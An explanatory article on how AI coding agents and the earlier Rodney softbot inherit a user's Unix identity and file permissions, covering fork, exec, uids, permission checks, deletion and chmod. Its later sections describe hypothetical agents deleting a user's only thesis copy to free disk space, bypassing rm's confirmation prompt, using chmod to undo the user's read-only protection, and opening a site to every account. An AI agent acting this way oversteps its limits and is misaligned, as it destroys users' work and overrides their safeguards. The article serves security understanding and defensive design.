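# How agent processes inherit a user's identity and privileges under Unix discretionary access control

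## Users, processes and permissions in Unix

Unix is a family of operating systems that includes Linux and macOS. Every running program has a number that identifies a user, and the operating system allows or refuses the program's requests largely based on that number. A program that someone starts can therefore read, change and delete nearly everything that person can. This system dates from the early 1970s and applies to an AI agent, which is given a goal and chooses its own commands, in the same way as to a text editor, which carries out its user's keystrokes.

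Most of the vocabulary goes back to 1974, when Ritchie and Thompson's *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* described the system they had written at Bell Laboratories for the PDP-11 minicomputer.

### The working parts

Unix identifies each person with an account, or *user*, by a user identification number (uid), and gives every new file the uid of the user who created it. A *group* is a set of users with its own number. Groups let colleagues share a file without opening it to everybody. They came slightly later. The 1974 paper has none, but *On the Security of UNIX* (Ritchie, 1977) describes every file as having both a user number and a group number. One uid belongs to the *super-user*, who is exempt from the usual checks on files.

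A *process* is a running program together with its memory, open files and current directory. If ten people run the same editor, the system has ten processes running the same program.

The *kernel* is the core of the operating system. It directly controls the disks, memory and network, and other programs have to go through it to use them. To open a file, a process sends the kernel a request, known as a *system call*, with the file's name and the kind of access it needs. Reiher's textbook chapter *Access Control* gives the example of a process requesting to read and write the file /var/foo. The call passes control to the operating system, which checks its record of the process to find which user the process belongs to. It compares that user with the file's access information, then either opens the file or returns an error code. The request contains no user name or password. Because the kernel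 takes the user's identity from its own record, a process cannot gain access by supplying a false one.

Users interact with the system through a *shell*, a program that reads the commands they type and starts the programs those commands name. The shell gets its uid at login. In the 1974 system, a process called init waited at each terminal, prompted for a name and password, checked them against a file, set its uid to the user's and then replaced itself with a shell. Every process the shell starts inherits that uid.

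The kernel treats the shell as an ordinary user program, and an administrator could replace it with another. At Bell Laboratories, users of a secretarial editing system went straight into the text editor at login, and people who logged in to play chess could run only the game. A shell can also run without a person at the keyboard. Ritchie and Thompson's shell could read commands from a file or a terminal, with no changes to the programs it started. An agent that sends commands to a shell uses a feature that Unix already had in 1974.

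### Protection between people

Time-sharing lets several people use one computer at once from separate terminals. The Bell Laboratories machine had 72 users, at most 14 of them at the same time, and 4,400 files. On a typical day, 30 people logged in and issued about 1,800 commands. The obvious danger was that another user might read a private file or overwrite a shared one by mistake. In their tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) name simultaneous use by several people as their key concern.

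One solution Saltzer and Schroeder describe puts a guard at each stored object, with a list of the users who may access it. The guard checks the list against a label that every running computation carries and cannot forge. The label establishes accountability. Saltzer and Schroeder define a user as "the individual who assumes accountability for the actions of an executing program". The Unix uid is such a label. The kernel uses it to identify who is accountable for a process, but it doesn't show who wrote the program or what the program is for.

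Treating each program as its user's instrument was a fair approximation at the time. The people at Bell Laboratories had written all the major software on the machine. The commands they used most edited, listed, removed and compiled files when a user told them to, and the user could stop a program with the delete key. Ritchie wrote that Unix "was not developed with security, in any realistic sense, in mind". It had essentially no defence against a program that filled up the disk, for instance. He relied on being able to find out fairly easily afterwards what had happened and which user was responsible, and he added that the laboratory had not had to deal with malicious users.

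That remedy works well when the user responsible also chose the action. Saltzer and Schroeder had already described a case where the user may not have chosen it, which gives rise to the Trojan horse problem. A program from an outside supplier needs access to the user's data to be useful, but the user cannot fully inspect the program.

### Whose discretion

Under *discretionary access control* (DAC), access depends on the identity of users and groups, and users themselves may change the rules. Saltzer and Schroeder used "discretionary" for systems in which whoever creates a file decides who else may use it. For example, if a user called alice owns the file notes.txt, she may keep it to herself, let her group read it or open it to everyone on the machine, without anyone's approval.

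They contrast this with the case of a manager with a new product line, who does not want any single employee to be able to give outsiders access by changing a file's access list. The manager needs rules that employees cannot alter, which are now usually called *mandatory*. In the military version, the system compares a person's clearance with the document's classification, and the owner can only restrict access further.

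The US Department of Defense (1985) defined discretionary access control in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for judging the security of computer systems. Jordan (1987) quotes the definition and explains it for manufacturers in *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems*. It is a little looser than Saltzer and Schroeder's. Controls count as discretionary if a subject that has a permission is "capable of passing that permission (perhaps indirectly) on to any other subject". On Unix, only the owner and the super-user can change a file's permissions, but anyone who can read the file can pass on that access indirectly by making a copy, because they own the copy and can set its permissions.

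Jordan also states that the user "or program operating on the user's behalf" may exercise this discretion. On most systems, she writes, any program that runs for a user inherits that user's access rights. So a process with alice's uid can both read notes.txt and change who else may read it.

*Access Control* (Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati, 2001) distinguishes users from processes. Users are the people for whom permissions are set, and processes submit requests on their behalf once they have logged in. In everyday speech, "alice opened the file" means that a process opened it for her. Mandatory policies use this distinction, but discretionary policies ignore it and evaluate every request from a process against its user's permissions.

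Unix stores the access rules for each file in a few bits. In 1974 each file had six permission bits, for reading, writing and executing by the owner and by everyone else. By 1977 there were three more for the group. Reiher attributes this compact design to the price of storage, since a full list of names for every file would have taken more disk space than the designers could afford. He also says that Unix had nine bits from the start, which the 1974 paper does not support. Such lists predate Unix. CTSS, an earlier time-sharing system, had a cruder, condensed list, and Multics had a fuller one that named users and groups.

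None of these entries refers to a particular running program. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) attributes this to access lists' need for a stable list of names. Processes start and exit too quickly for anyone to maintain such a list, so administrators write rules about accounts, whose holders they know. Miller, Yee and Shapiro knew of no access-list system that treated individual processes as separate subjects.

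Miller and colleagues use the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without having to select it. Their example is Unix file permissions. A program that asks to open a file does not choose which credentials to present, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which user owns the process.

### Programs that choose their own commands

An *agent* is a program that receives a goal and chooses which commands to run to reach it. A shell script, by contrast, runs commands that its author chose in advance.

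Researchers at the University of Washington built Rodney, an early agent for Unix, and first circulated a report on it in November 1992. In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal call it a softbot, short for software robot, meaning an agent that issues commands to a software environment and interprets the responses. Some commands change the environment, such as mv, which renames a file, while others supply information about it, such as ls, which lists a directory. A user could have Rodney watch a bulletin board for posts containing the word "bicycle", keep every file in a shared directory readable by the group, or compress, at midnight, all files over 10 megabytes that nobody had modified for more than a week. The user stated the desired result in a formal language, and Rodney's planner assembled the steps from a library of more than forty Unix commands, each with a description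 of its preconditions and effects.

A coding agent of 2026 does comparable work for a software developer, with a language model in place of the planner. The developer might ask it in ordinary English to find out why a test is failing and fix it. The model, which usually runs on its provider's computers, writes a command. A program on the developer's machine executes the command, commonly through a shell, and sends the output back to the model. The kernel deals only with that local program, which ordinarily has the developer's uid. According to *Zero Ambient Authority*, a blog post by grith, a company that sells a security layer for such agents, the agent can then read every file the user's account can read and reach every network address the machine can reach. The company has an interest in alarming its readers, but its claim about files follows directly from the rules above, unless someone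 has added further restrictions.

Both programs run the same loop. The user supplies a goal, the agent chooses a command and the system executes it. The agent then uses the output to choose the next command, until it reaches the goal or gives up. Rodney was designed to alternate between planning and executing because no program starts with a complete list of the files on the machines it can reach, and the information it does have goes out of date as people rename files and log in and out. When a command failed, Rodney's planner went back to its most recent choice and tried another option. The main difference is that Rodney could use only commands that someone had described for it, while a language model can write any command line, including short programs of its own.

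*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives an example from the project after it had expanded beyond Unix to the internet. A user asks the softbot to send the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), and the softbot issues the necessary commands itself. It cannot determine from its records whether they list every Mitchell there, so it runs `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, which looks up users on another machine, and asks the user to pick one if several names come back. It then has to find Mitchell's e-mail address and choose a format, because a memo with figures is better sent as a finished PostScript document than as source text.

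A plan could include changing a file's permissions. Rodney's library has an entry for wc, which counts the words in a file. One of its preconditions is that the file be readable, and the entry lets the planner meet this condition by any means, including a change to the world. The notation therefore allowed a plan that made an unreadable file readable and then counted its words. If the user owned the file, the kernel would have had no basis for refusing either step.

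Etzioni and Weld state as a design principle that the request indicates what the human wants, and the softbot is responsible for deciding how and when to satisfy it. They also regarded this as the softbot's greatest danger. A softbot told to bring disk use below 90 percent might achieve the goal by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape. Each deletion would reach the kernel as a system call from a process with the owner's uid, just as if the owner had typed the command. This raises the questions of what such a program receives from its user and what information the kernel has about why the program acts.

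## How an agent process acquires the user's identity

A Unix process normally starts another program by copying itself with the *fork* system call, and the copy then loads the new program with *exec*. The copy has the same uid as the original, and *exec* ordinarily doesn't change it. An agent and every command it runs get the user's identity this way, without any setup by the agent's developer or user.

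### Three uids and a list of groups

The Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page defines several uids for each process. The *real uid* identifies the process's owner. The kernel uses the *effective uid* to decide what the process may do. The *saved uid* is a copy of the effective uid, made when the process loaded its current program. It lets a program that uses two identities switch away from one and return to it later. In an ordinary program, all three uids are equal.

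Linux adds a fourth uid, the filesystem uid, which it uses to check file access. The kernel updates it whenever the effective uid changes, so the two normally match and file access works as on other Unix systems.

Groups follow the same pattern, with a real, an effective and a saved group number. A process also has a list of *supplementary groups*, the other groups its user belongs to. On current Linux systems the list can hold up to 65,536 entries.

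### Login

Suppose a user called ana has uid 1000 and primary group 1000. She also belongs to group 2000, which she shares with colleagues who maintain a website.

The program that logs her in runs as the super-user, because it has to be able to take on the identity of anyone with an account. It checks her password and finds her line in /etc/passwd, a file with one line per account. Hers might be:

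`ana:x:1000:1000::/home/ana:/bin/bash`

The first 1000 is ana's uid and the second is her primary group. Her home directory and shell come at the end. Login takes the user and group numbers from this file, according to the Linux manual's *login(1)* page. Her other group memberships are in /etc/group. The library function initgroups, described in the Linux manual's *initgroups(3)* page, reads that file and gives the process every group that lists ana as a member. Login has to do this before it gives up the super-user's uid, because it then loses the privilege to set groups.

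Login then changes its uid to 1000. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, lays down what happens when a privileged process does this with the call setuid. As the POSIX Programmer's Manual's *setuid(3p)* page explains, the call sets the real, effective and saved uids together. The process keeps no copy of the super-user's number that it could go back to. (Many Linux systems also record a separate audit identity at login, which matters for the logs.)

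Finally, login sets environment variables and starts ana's shell. *Environment variables* are named strings that one program passes to the next, such as HOME=/home/ana and USER=ana. The kernel does not use them to check permissions. If ana changes USER to bob, some programs may address her as bob, but the kernel still uses her user ID, 1000.

### From the shell to the agent

Ana changes to the directory /home/ana/site and types `agent`, the name of an imaginary coding agent. Her shell calls fork, and the kernel creates a second process, the shell's *child*.

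The child has the same uids and groups as its parent. It is an exact duplicate of the parent except for the differences listed on the Linux manual's *fork(2)* page. For example, the child has its own process number (PID), its count of processor time restarts at zero, and it has none of its parent's timers or pending signals. The list does not include uids or groups. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *fork(3p)* page gives its own list of exceptions, then states that every other characteristic POSIX defines, which includes uids and groups, is the same in parent and child.

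At this point both processes are running the shell's code. The code checks fork's return value, which is 0 in the child and the child's PID in the parent, to determine which process it is running in. The parent waits, while the child calls exec to load the agent.

The Linux form of the call, execve, takes three arguments, none of which names a user: the program file, the words of the command line and the environment. The process and its PID stay the same and only the program inside it changes, so *execve(2)* (2026) in the Linux manual warns against describing this step as executing a new process. The new program overwrites the old one's memory, so anything the shell held only in memory is gone, but the kernel's record of the process mostly survives. *exec(3p)* in the POSIX Programmer's Manual lists what the new program must inherit, including the real uid, the real group, the supplementary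 groups, the working directory and the umask. Unless the program file has a special marking, the effective uid also stays the same, and the kernel copies it into the saved uid.

The agent therefore begins with more than ana's numbers:

- **Working directory.** The agent starts in /home/ana/site. If it opens index.html without giving a full path, it gets the file of that name in ana's directory.
- **Umask.** This setting removes permissions from newly created files. Programs commonly request 666, which in Unix's octal notation means that everyone may read and write. With a umask of 022 the file gets 644 instead, so only the owner may write to it. Files that the agent creates have the same default permissions as ana's own.
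- **Open files.** A process refers to each file it has open by a small number, a *file descriptor*. The child gets copies of its parent's descriptors, and they stay open through exec unless the programmer has marked them to close. Parent and child even share their position in the file, so if one reads a line, the other continues from the next. The kernel checks permission when a process opens a file, so a child can go on using an inherited descriptor without another check.
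- **Environment variables.** By default the agent receives everything the shell exports, which may include passwords and access keys.

Unlike the rest of what a process inherits, the environment is an argument to execve, so the calling program can leave variables out. An agent's developer can therefore give commands fewer variables than the agent received, without special privilege, but cannot use the call to choose their uid.

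### From the agent to a command

Ana asks the agent to check whether the links on her site work. The model outputs the command line `python3 check.py; echo finished`, which the local agent program has to run. A typical agent would run it as follows.

1. The agent asks the kernel for a *pipe*, a channel through which one process can send text to another.
2. It calls fork. The child connects its output to the pipe and uses exec to load a shell, with the command line as an argument.
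3. This second shell calls fork as well, and its child loads python3. The shell itself has to stay, because it still has to print "finished".
4. Python runs the script. The agent reads the output from the pipe and sends it to the model.

While the script runs, ana has four processes. The PIDs here are invented.

| Program | PID | Parent's PID | Real, effective and saved uid | Primary group | Supplementary group |
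|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ana's login shell | 2100 | 2050 | 1000, 1000, 1000 | 1000 | 2000 |
| the agent | 2140 | 2100 | 1000, 1000, 1000 | 1000 | 2000 |
| the shell for the command | 2175 | 2140 | 1000, 1000, 1000 | 1000 | 2000 |
| python3 | 2176 | 2175 | 1000, 1000, 1000 | 1000 | 2000 |

Ana can check this on Linux, where the kernel lists each process's IDs in a file called status. For the Python process, the file is /proc/2176/status, and its uid line shows 1000 four times. The fourth value is the filesystem uid. The other three processes have the same line. Following the parent PIDs upwards shows that the script descends from the agent, but the ordinary file permission check doesn't use parent PIDs.

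An administrator can also limit how many processes a user may have. Linux applies the limit per real uid, so all four processes count toward ana's limit. If the agent starts too many, fork can fail in ana's own shell.

Inheritance runs only from parent to child. Suppose the model's next command is `cd images`. The agent starts a new shell, which moves to the images directory and exits. The agent is still in /home/ana/site, and the next shell it starts will begin there too. A variable or umask that a command sets is also lost when its shell exits. For such changes to persist, an agent that starts a new shell for each command has to keep track of them itself.

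### Set-user-ID programs

Ana has to be able to change her password, but she isn't allowed to write to the file that stores it. Unix solves this with the *set-user-ID bit* on the program file. When a process loads a program with this bit, the kernel sets the process's effective and saved uids to those of the file's owner. The passwd program belongs to the super-user, whose uid is 0, so when Ana runs it, her process has real uid 1000, effective uid 0 and saved uid 0. The program's code then limits what she can do with that privilege. An agent can start the same programs with the same result, including sudo, which runs commands as another user if the administrator's rules allow it. The kernel ignores the bit on scripts and for any process that has set the no_new_privs attribute.

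### Why an agent cannot give up the uid

A cautious developer might want the agent to drop ana's identity as soon as it starts. The system call for this is setresuid, which requests new values for all three uids. According to the Linux manual's *setresuid(2)* page, an unprivileged process may set each uid only to a value that one of the three already has. If it requests any other value, the call fails and leaves all three uids unchanged. A privileged process, which on Linux means one with CAP_SETUID, may choose any value. CAP_SETUID is one of the *capabilities* into which Linux divides the super-user's power. The Open Group's *setresuid* (2024) page has the same rule in the current edition of POSIX, the first to include the call.

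A process with real uid r, effective uid e and saved uid s can change each of them only to a value in the set {r, e, s}. After login, ana's shell has r = e = s = 1000, so the set contains only 1000. Fork copies all three values. Exec of an ordinary program keeps r and e and sets s equal to e. None of these operations can introduce another number, so every descendant of ana's shell also has 1000 for all three. This can change only if one of these processes loads a program whose file carries extra privilege, such as one with the set-user-ID bit.

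The kernel stops a process from switching to another uid, even to give up power, because uids are not ranked. An account with uid 1001 has its own files, and a process that could switch from ana's uid to 1001 would be able to open them. The kernel cannot distinguish a switch meant to give up access to ana's files from one meant to gain access to someone else's.

Supplementary groups are equally hard to drop. According to *INITGROUPS(3)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual, any change to the list through the related call setgroups requires privilege, so the agent cannot leave group 2000 even though ana's task doesn't involve it. Leaving a group can widen access, because a file's permissions may deny its group something that they allow everyone else.

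To run the agent as another user, ana needs an administrator to create a second account and give her a way to start programs under it, such as a sudo rule. Like login, a privileged program then changes its uid while it still has the right to, before loading the agent.

An agent can still restrict itself in other ways. On Linux, an unprivileged process can use Landlock to limit its own future access to files. The process keeps its uid, and the kernel applies the Landlock restrictions in addition to the usual permission check.

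### User namespaces

Linux has a partial exception. A *user namespace* is a group of processes with its own numbering of users, and since Linux 3.8 an unprivileged process has been able to create one. The Linux manual's *user_namespaces(7)* page describes how a file called uid_map translates between the numbers inside and outside. Ana's agent could write this line to it:

`0 1000 1`

The line maps uid 0 inside the namespace to uid 1000 outside, for a range of one uid. A command that looks up its uid inside the namespace now gets 0, the superuser's uid.

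File access changes very little. When a process in the namespace opens a file, the kernel translates its uid back to the original 1000 and makes the usual permission check. The process can read whatever ana could read before, but not other users' private files, and any file it creates belongs to ana. The agent could have chosen a uid other than 0 inside the namespace, but it cannot choose which outside uid that maps to. Without privilege in the parent namespace, it may write only a single line to the uid map, and that line must map its own effective uid. Mapping any other user's uid requires CAP_SETUID in the parent namespace, which again means an administrator's help.

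A user namespace can still help confine an agent. The process that creates one has full capabilities inside it, which let it create further namespaces, including one with its own directory layout. A launcher could use this to show the agent the project directory but not the rest of ana's home, without needing an administrator. The agent could reach fewer files, but the kernel would still treat its uid as 1000 in every file check.

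### Whose identity Rodney used

Rodney, the Unix softbot that Etzioni and colleagues built in the early 1990s, most likely ran under the uid of the person it served. They do not state the uid, so this has to be inferred from the design.

One component, the executor, issued all of Rodney's commands to a Unix shell. If a person started Rodney from an ordinary account, the shell and its commands had that person's uid by the rules above.

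The sample programs in Rodney's action language suggest the same thing. Two of them look up the softbot's current user, and one sends this user the message "Neal logged in." when a colleague logs in to a machine called june. The current user is evidently a person who reads mail.

The other action, which prints a file, is better evidence that Rodney ran under the person's account. It first stores the current user in the variable ?user with the expression `(current.user softbot ?user)`. It then looks up the printer that this user prefers and sends the file there with the Unix command lpr. To report on progress, it searches the print queue for a job owned by ?user with the right file name and printer. Print queues ordinarily record the account that ran lpr as the job's owner. If Rodney had run under an account of its own, its jobs would have carried that account's name, and a search for the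 person's job would have found nothing. The code would also work if ?user were Rodney's own account, but then the preferred printer and the mail would have belonged to the softbot and not to a person. The inference depends on how the print queue at the University of Washington labelled its jobs, and the example is a program listing, not a record of a run.

Rodney also had to account for the inherited working directory. Before it could run wc, the word-counting command, its planner had to make sure the softbot's current directory contained the file, so a plan could include a cd first. This works only if both commands go to the same shell, or if the executor restores the directory before running wc.

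Etzioni and colleagues were developing an e-mail interface to make Rodney easier to reach. Commands requested by mail would have run under the uid of the Rodney process, even if the sender was not the person who had started it. They also wrote that a softbot could log in to another machine, copy itself there and start a new process. The second machine's login program would then have assigned the uid from its own list of accounts.

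### Coding agents

Today's coding agents get their identity in the same way. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) states that an agent running on a personal laptop in the user's own environment has the user's access permissions. The developer blog post *Your coding agent has your keys* says the same of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Their processes inherit the user's uid, file permissions and environment, and when they call git or a test runner, those commands run as child processes under the same account.

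Neither source reports a test of this claim, but Ana can check it by asking her agent to run `id`, a command that prints the uid and groups of the process that runs it. If the agent started in the ordinary way, she will see uid 1000 and groups 1000 and 2000, just as when she runs the command herself.

The model usually runs on the provider's computers, but the new process still gets its uid from the process that calls fork on ana's laptop. Vyskočil and colleagues warn that the vendor of a commercial service can in effect execute arbitrary commands on the user's machine, and they recommend keeping open the option of self-hosted models. Self-hosting would remove the outside vendor, but the model's commands would still run under ana's uid if she started the agent from her own shell.

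Both products also have sandbox modes. According to *Your coding agent has your keys*, Claude Code's documentation describes an operating-system sandbox for shell commands and their child processes, and Codex has a mode that confines the agent to the current directory and disables the network. The post names Landlock and its macOS counterpart, Seatbelt, as ways to build such restrictions. A command restricted by either one still has uid 1000, but the kernel refuses some requests it would otherwise grant ana.

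## How the kernel decides whether an agent may touch a file

Without a sandbox, the kernel decides whether ana's agent may open a file using only the process's effective uid and groups, the file's owner, group and permission bits, and the kind of access the process requests. It makes the same check on every directory in the path before it checks the file itself.

### Finding the file

The kernel looks up a path such as /home/ana/site/index.html one name at a time. According to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* page, the kernel starts at the root directory, finds home there, then finds ana in home, and so on. Each lookup requires *search permission* on the directory, which a directory's execute bit grants. If the process lacks this permission on any directory along the way, the call fails with "Permission denied", whatever the file's own permissions.

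Read permission on a directory lets a process list the names inside. A process that may search a directory but not read it can still open a file there if it already knows the name.

If a path does not begin with a slash, such as `index.html`, the kernel starts from the agent's working directory, here `site`. It therefore checks search permission on `site` but not on the three directories above it.

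An agent started in site can still follow paths out of it, either through `..`, which names the parent directory, or through a *symbolic link*, a name that stands for another path. If site contains a link called drafts that points to /home/ana/private, a command that opens drafts/letter.txt leaves site, and the kernel checks the directories on the new path instead. Linux follows up to 40 symbolic links in a single path.

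### Owner, group or other

Each of the three octal digits in a file's mode is a sum, with 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. Mode 640 therefore lets the owner read and write, lets the group read and gives everyone else nothing. The kernel uses only one of the three digits for any given process:

```
allowed(euid, groups, owner, group, mode, wanted):
    if euid == owner:           bits = first digit of mode
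    else if group in groups:    bits = second digit of mode
    else:                       bits = third digit of mode

    if bits include everything in wanted:    return yes
    if euid == 0:    return yes, except for executing a file
                     that has no execute bit in any digit
    return no
```

Here `groups` holds the process's effective group and all its supplementary groups. A process can open a file only if this function returns yes for search permission on each directory in the path, and then for the requested access to the file.

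Suppose ana's colleague bob has uid 1001 and also belongs to group 2000, which maintains the website. Ana's agent and bob's text editor both try to open /home/ana/site/index.html for reading and writing.

| Object | Owner | Group | Mode | Access needed | Digit for ana's agent | Digit for bob's editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| / | 0 | 0 | 755 | search | other, 5 | other, 5 |
| /home | 0 | 0 | 755 | search | other, 5 | other, 5 |
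| /home/ana | 1000 | 1000 | 711 | search | owner, 7 | other, 1 |
| /home/ana/site | 1000 | 2000 | 750 | search | owner, 7 | group, 5 |
| index.html | 1000 | 2000 | 640 | read and write | owner, 6 | group, 4 |

The kernel grants the agent access to the file. Bob's editor passes every directory check but fails at the last row, because the group has only read permission. It would succeed if it requested only read access. If ana changed her home directory to mode 700, bob's editor would fail at the third row, regardless of the permissions on index.html.

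The kernel uses the first class that matches, even when a later digit grants more access. If ana owns a file with mode 044, her own processes can't open it, but everyone else's can read it. Mode 604 denies access to the file's group but lets users outside the group read the file. Linux shares this rule with other Unix systems. Under the POSIX definitions that The Open Group publishes, a process belongs to a file's group class only if it is not in the owner class, and to the "other" class only if it is in neither.

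On Linux, the exemption for uid 0 comes from two capabilities. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE bypasses the checks on reading, writing and executing. CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH covers only reading files and reading or searching directories, according to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page. A backup program could therefore be given only CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH. An agent that ana starts as the super-user through sudo normally has both capabilities, so the permission bits protect almost nothing on the machine from it.

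### Access control lists

Nine bits cannot express a rule such as "bob may read this file, but nobody else in his group may". Many Unix systems therefore let an owner attach an *access control list* (ACL) to a file. Grünbacher, who wrote about the Linux version, notes that ACLs never formally became a POSIX standard. According to Arch Linux's *ACL(5)* manual page, each entry gives a user or group some combination of read, write and execute permissions. A directory can also have a default ACL, which sets the initial entries for new files created in it.

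Ana cannot use such a list to give her agent less access than she has, because its entries name only users and groups.

Lists also make it hard to find out what an agent can reach. Reiher points out that a file's list makes it easy to see who may open that file, but finding everything one user may open means examining every list on the system. The nine-bit scheme has the same drawback, so Ana has no single record of what her agent can reach. On Linux she could run `find / -writable`, which goes through the directories open to her and checks whether she can write to each file.

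### Deleting a file

Etzioni and Weld's example of a dangerous request was "Reduce disk utilization below 90%". Suppose ana gives this goal to a softbot that runs under her uid. Her disk holds 100 megabytes (MB), of which 90.4 are in use, so the softbot has to free more than 0.4 MB. The directory /home/ana/thesis has mode 755 and contains three files, all owned by ana. The sizes are invented.

| File | Contents | Size | Mode | Disk use after deletion |
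|---|---|---|---|---|
| paper.tex | source text of her thesis, the only copy | 0.5 MB | 444 | 89.9% |
| paper.dvi | typeset pages, which LaTeX can produce again from paper.tex | 0.6 MB | 644 | 89.8% |
| core | memory image left by a crashed program | 6.0 MB | 600 | 84.4% |

Deleting any one of the files achieves the goal. Etzioni and Weld made this point about *sound* planners, which output only plans guaranteed to work. Soundness does not help the user, because several plans can reach the same goal with very different side effects.

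To protect paper.tex, Ana set its mode to 444, which lets nobody, including her, write to it. Suppose the softbot still picks it for deletion and calls *unlink*, the system call for deleting files. The kernel handles the request as follows.

1. It looks up the path and checks search permission on /, /home, /home/ana and thesis. All four checks pass.
2. It checks write permission on thesis. The softbot's effective uid is 1000, which owns the directory, so the first digit of 755 applies. It is 7, which includes writing.
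3. It checks for a few special obstacles, such as a read-only disk, and finds none.
4. It removes the name paper.tex from the directory. No other name refers to the file and no process has it open, so its 0.5 MB become free.

The mode of paper.tex does not affect whether the softbot can delete it. A file's name is an entry in its directory, and removing the entry changes the directory. The Linux manual's *unlink(2)* page lists missing write access to the directory as a reason for refusal, but not missing write access to the file. The softbot could even delete a file in ana's thesis directory that belongs to the super-user and has mode 600, although it could not read that file.

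Write permission on the file governs its contents. The two permissions combine like this for a process with ana's uid:

| Mode of thesis | Mode of paper.tex | Can it delete paper.tex? | Can it overwrite or empty paper.tex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 755 | 644 | yes | yes |
| 755 | 444 | yes | no |
| 555 | 644 | no | yes |
| 555 | 444 | no | no |

In the third row, the softbot could still meet its goal without deleting a file. It could truncate paper.tex to zero bytes, which would free the same 0.5 MB and lose the same text.

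Deleting a file does not always free space at once. The kernel keeps the contents while the file has another name (a *hard link*) or any process has it open. If a print program still had paper.tex open, unlink would succeed but disk use would stay at 90.4 percent. A softbot that then checked disk use would find its goal unmet and might delete a second file. Etzioni and colleagues designed Rodney's planner to backtrack when a command succeeds without achieving its purpose. Backtracking does not undo the deletion, because Unix has no system call that reverses an unlink.

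The kernel does not check a large deletion more strictly than a small one. Unlink removes one name, and a directory must be empty before a process can remove it, so a command that deletes a project of a thousand files makes at least a thousand separate requests. The kernel applies the same check to each request and does not track how many files the command has already deleted.

### Shared directories and the sticky bit

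The rule about directories is awkward when people share one. If ana changes site to mode 770 so that her colleagues can add pages, bob's processes can delete her files there, even those they cannot read.

The *sticky bit* on a directory restricts this. With it, the condition for deletion becomes:

```
may_delete(process, directory, file):
    the process may write to and search the directory
    and ( the directory has no sticky bit
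          or euid == owner of the file
          or euid == owner of the directory
          or the process is privileged )
```

The usual example is /tmp, where every user may create temporary files. According to NetBSD's *sticky(7)* manual page, the sticky bit stops users from deleting or renaming each other's files there. It would stop bob's agent from deleting ana's pages. Ana's agent meets the second condition in the list for every file she owns, so the bit does not protect her files from it.

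### When rm asks first

Running `rm paper.tex` at a terminal brings up a confirmation prompt if the file is write-protected. The prompt comes from `rm`, the deletion command, which checks the file's mode before making the system call. The kernel would delete the file without the prompt.

The Open Group's *rm* (2024) sets out exactly when the program must ask about an ordinary file:

`(not -f) and ((file not writable and input is a terminal) or -i)`

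The option -f suppresses questions and -i requests them. If a command line contains both, the later one counts. Some users have their shell turn every `rm` into `rm -i`, but a `-f` further along the line cancels that. For ana's files the formula gives these results:

| Command | Where rm reads its input | Does rm ask? |
|---|---|---|
| `rm paper.tex` | terminal | yes |
| `rm paper.tex` | pipe | no |
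| `rm -i paper.tex` | pipe | yes |
| `rm -f paper.tex` | terminal | no |
| `rm paper.dvi` | terminal | no |

The second row matters most for agents. An agent program often connects a command's input to a pipe or an empty file, since no person is there to type. The same command that would have asked ana to confirm then deletes her thesis without prompting. If rm does ask, an agent that controls the input can answer "y". It can also bypass rm with a two-line Python script that calls unlink directly.

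Other safeguards in rm also apply only to programs that follow the rm specification. The standard requires rm to refuse to remove the root directory and the names `.` and `..`, to avoid accidents with commands like `rm -r .*`, in which the pattern could match the parent directory.

### Permission to change permissions

Ana could set both thesis and paper.tex to read-only, as in the last row of the table on deletion. Her softbot's first attempt would then fail. It could run two commands instead:

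`chmod u+w /home/ana/thesis`
`rm -f /home/ana/thesis/paper.tex`

The first gives the owner write permission on the directory, and the second then passes the kernel's check. The system call behind chmod requires that the caller's effective uid match the file's owner or that the process have the capability CAP_FOWNER, according to the Linux manual's *chmod(2)* page. The Open Group's *chmod, fchmodat* has the same condition for POSIX systems in general, with "appropriate privileges" in place of the Linux capability. The file's current mode doesn't matter, so an owner can change a file from 000, which permits nothing, to 600 and then read it.

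For files that ana owns, the owner's digit therefore guards only against accidents. An agent running as ana can change a file's mode, and may well do so as the obvious fix when it reads "Permission denied" in a command's output. The digits for group and other do constrain other people, because bob's processes cannot change the mode of ana's files, even if she gives his group write access.

The agent also inherits ana's power to give other accounts access to her files. Suppose the web server runs under uid 33, belongs to neither of ana's groups and cannot read her site. Visitors get an error page, and ana asks her agent to fix it. The server needs only search permission on `site` and read permission on the pages, and the agent could grant just those. It could also run `chmod -R a+rwX /home/ana/site`, which fixes the error but lets every account on the machine read and alter every file in the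 directory, including any configuration file that contains a password. The kernel allows either change because the agent runs under the uid that owns the files.

Such a change outlasts the agent because the kernel stores the mode with the file, whereas a new umask or working directory disappears with the process that set it. Bob could still read the configuration file months later, and nobody could tell from its permission bits whether ana or her agent had given him access.

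A few measures prevent even a process with the owner's uid from deleting a file. The kernel refuses to unlink a file marked immutable or append-only, and on Linux a process needs privilege to set or clear either mark. It also refuses deletions on a disk that the administrator has mounted read-only. A third measure is to give the file to a different account and keep it in a directory that account owns. Ana needs an administrator for this too, because changing a file's owner on Linux requires the CAP_CHOWN capability.

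### Goals that allow a change of permissions

Rodney's designers used a language called UWL to describe Unix commands to its planner and to specify which facts about the file system the planner could change in pursuit of a goal. UWL labels each effect of a command *cause* if it changes the environment and *observe* if it only supplies information.

The conditions that a command needs carry a matching label. The planner may meet a *satisfy* condition either by observing that it already holds or by making it hold. For a *find-out* condition, the planner must determine whether something is true without changing it.

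The description of wc has find-out conditions for the file's name and directory, and satisfy conditions for the file's readability and the softbot's working directory. Because readability is a satisfy condition, a plan can use chmod to change an unreadable file's permissions before running wc. If it were a find-out condition, Rodney could count the words only in files that were already readable.

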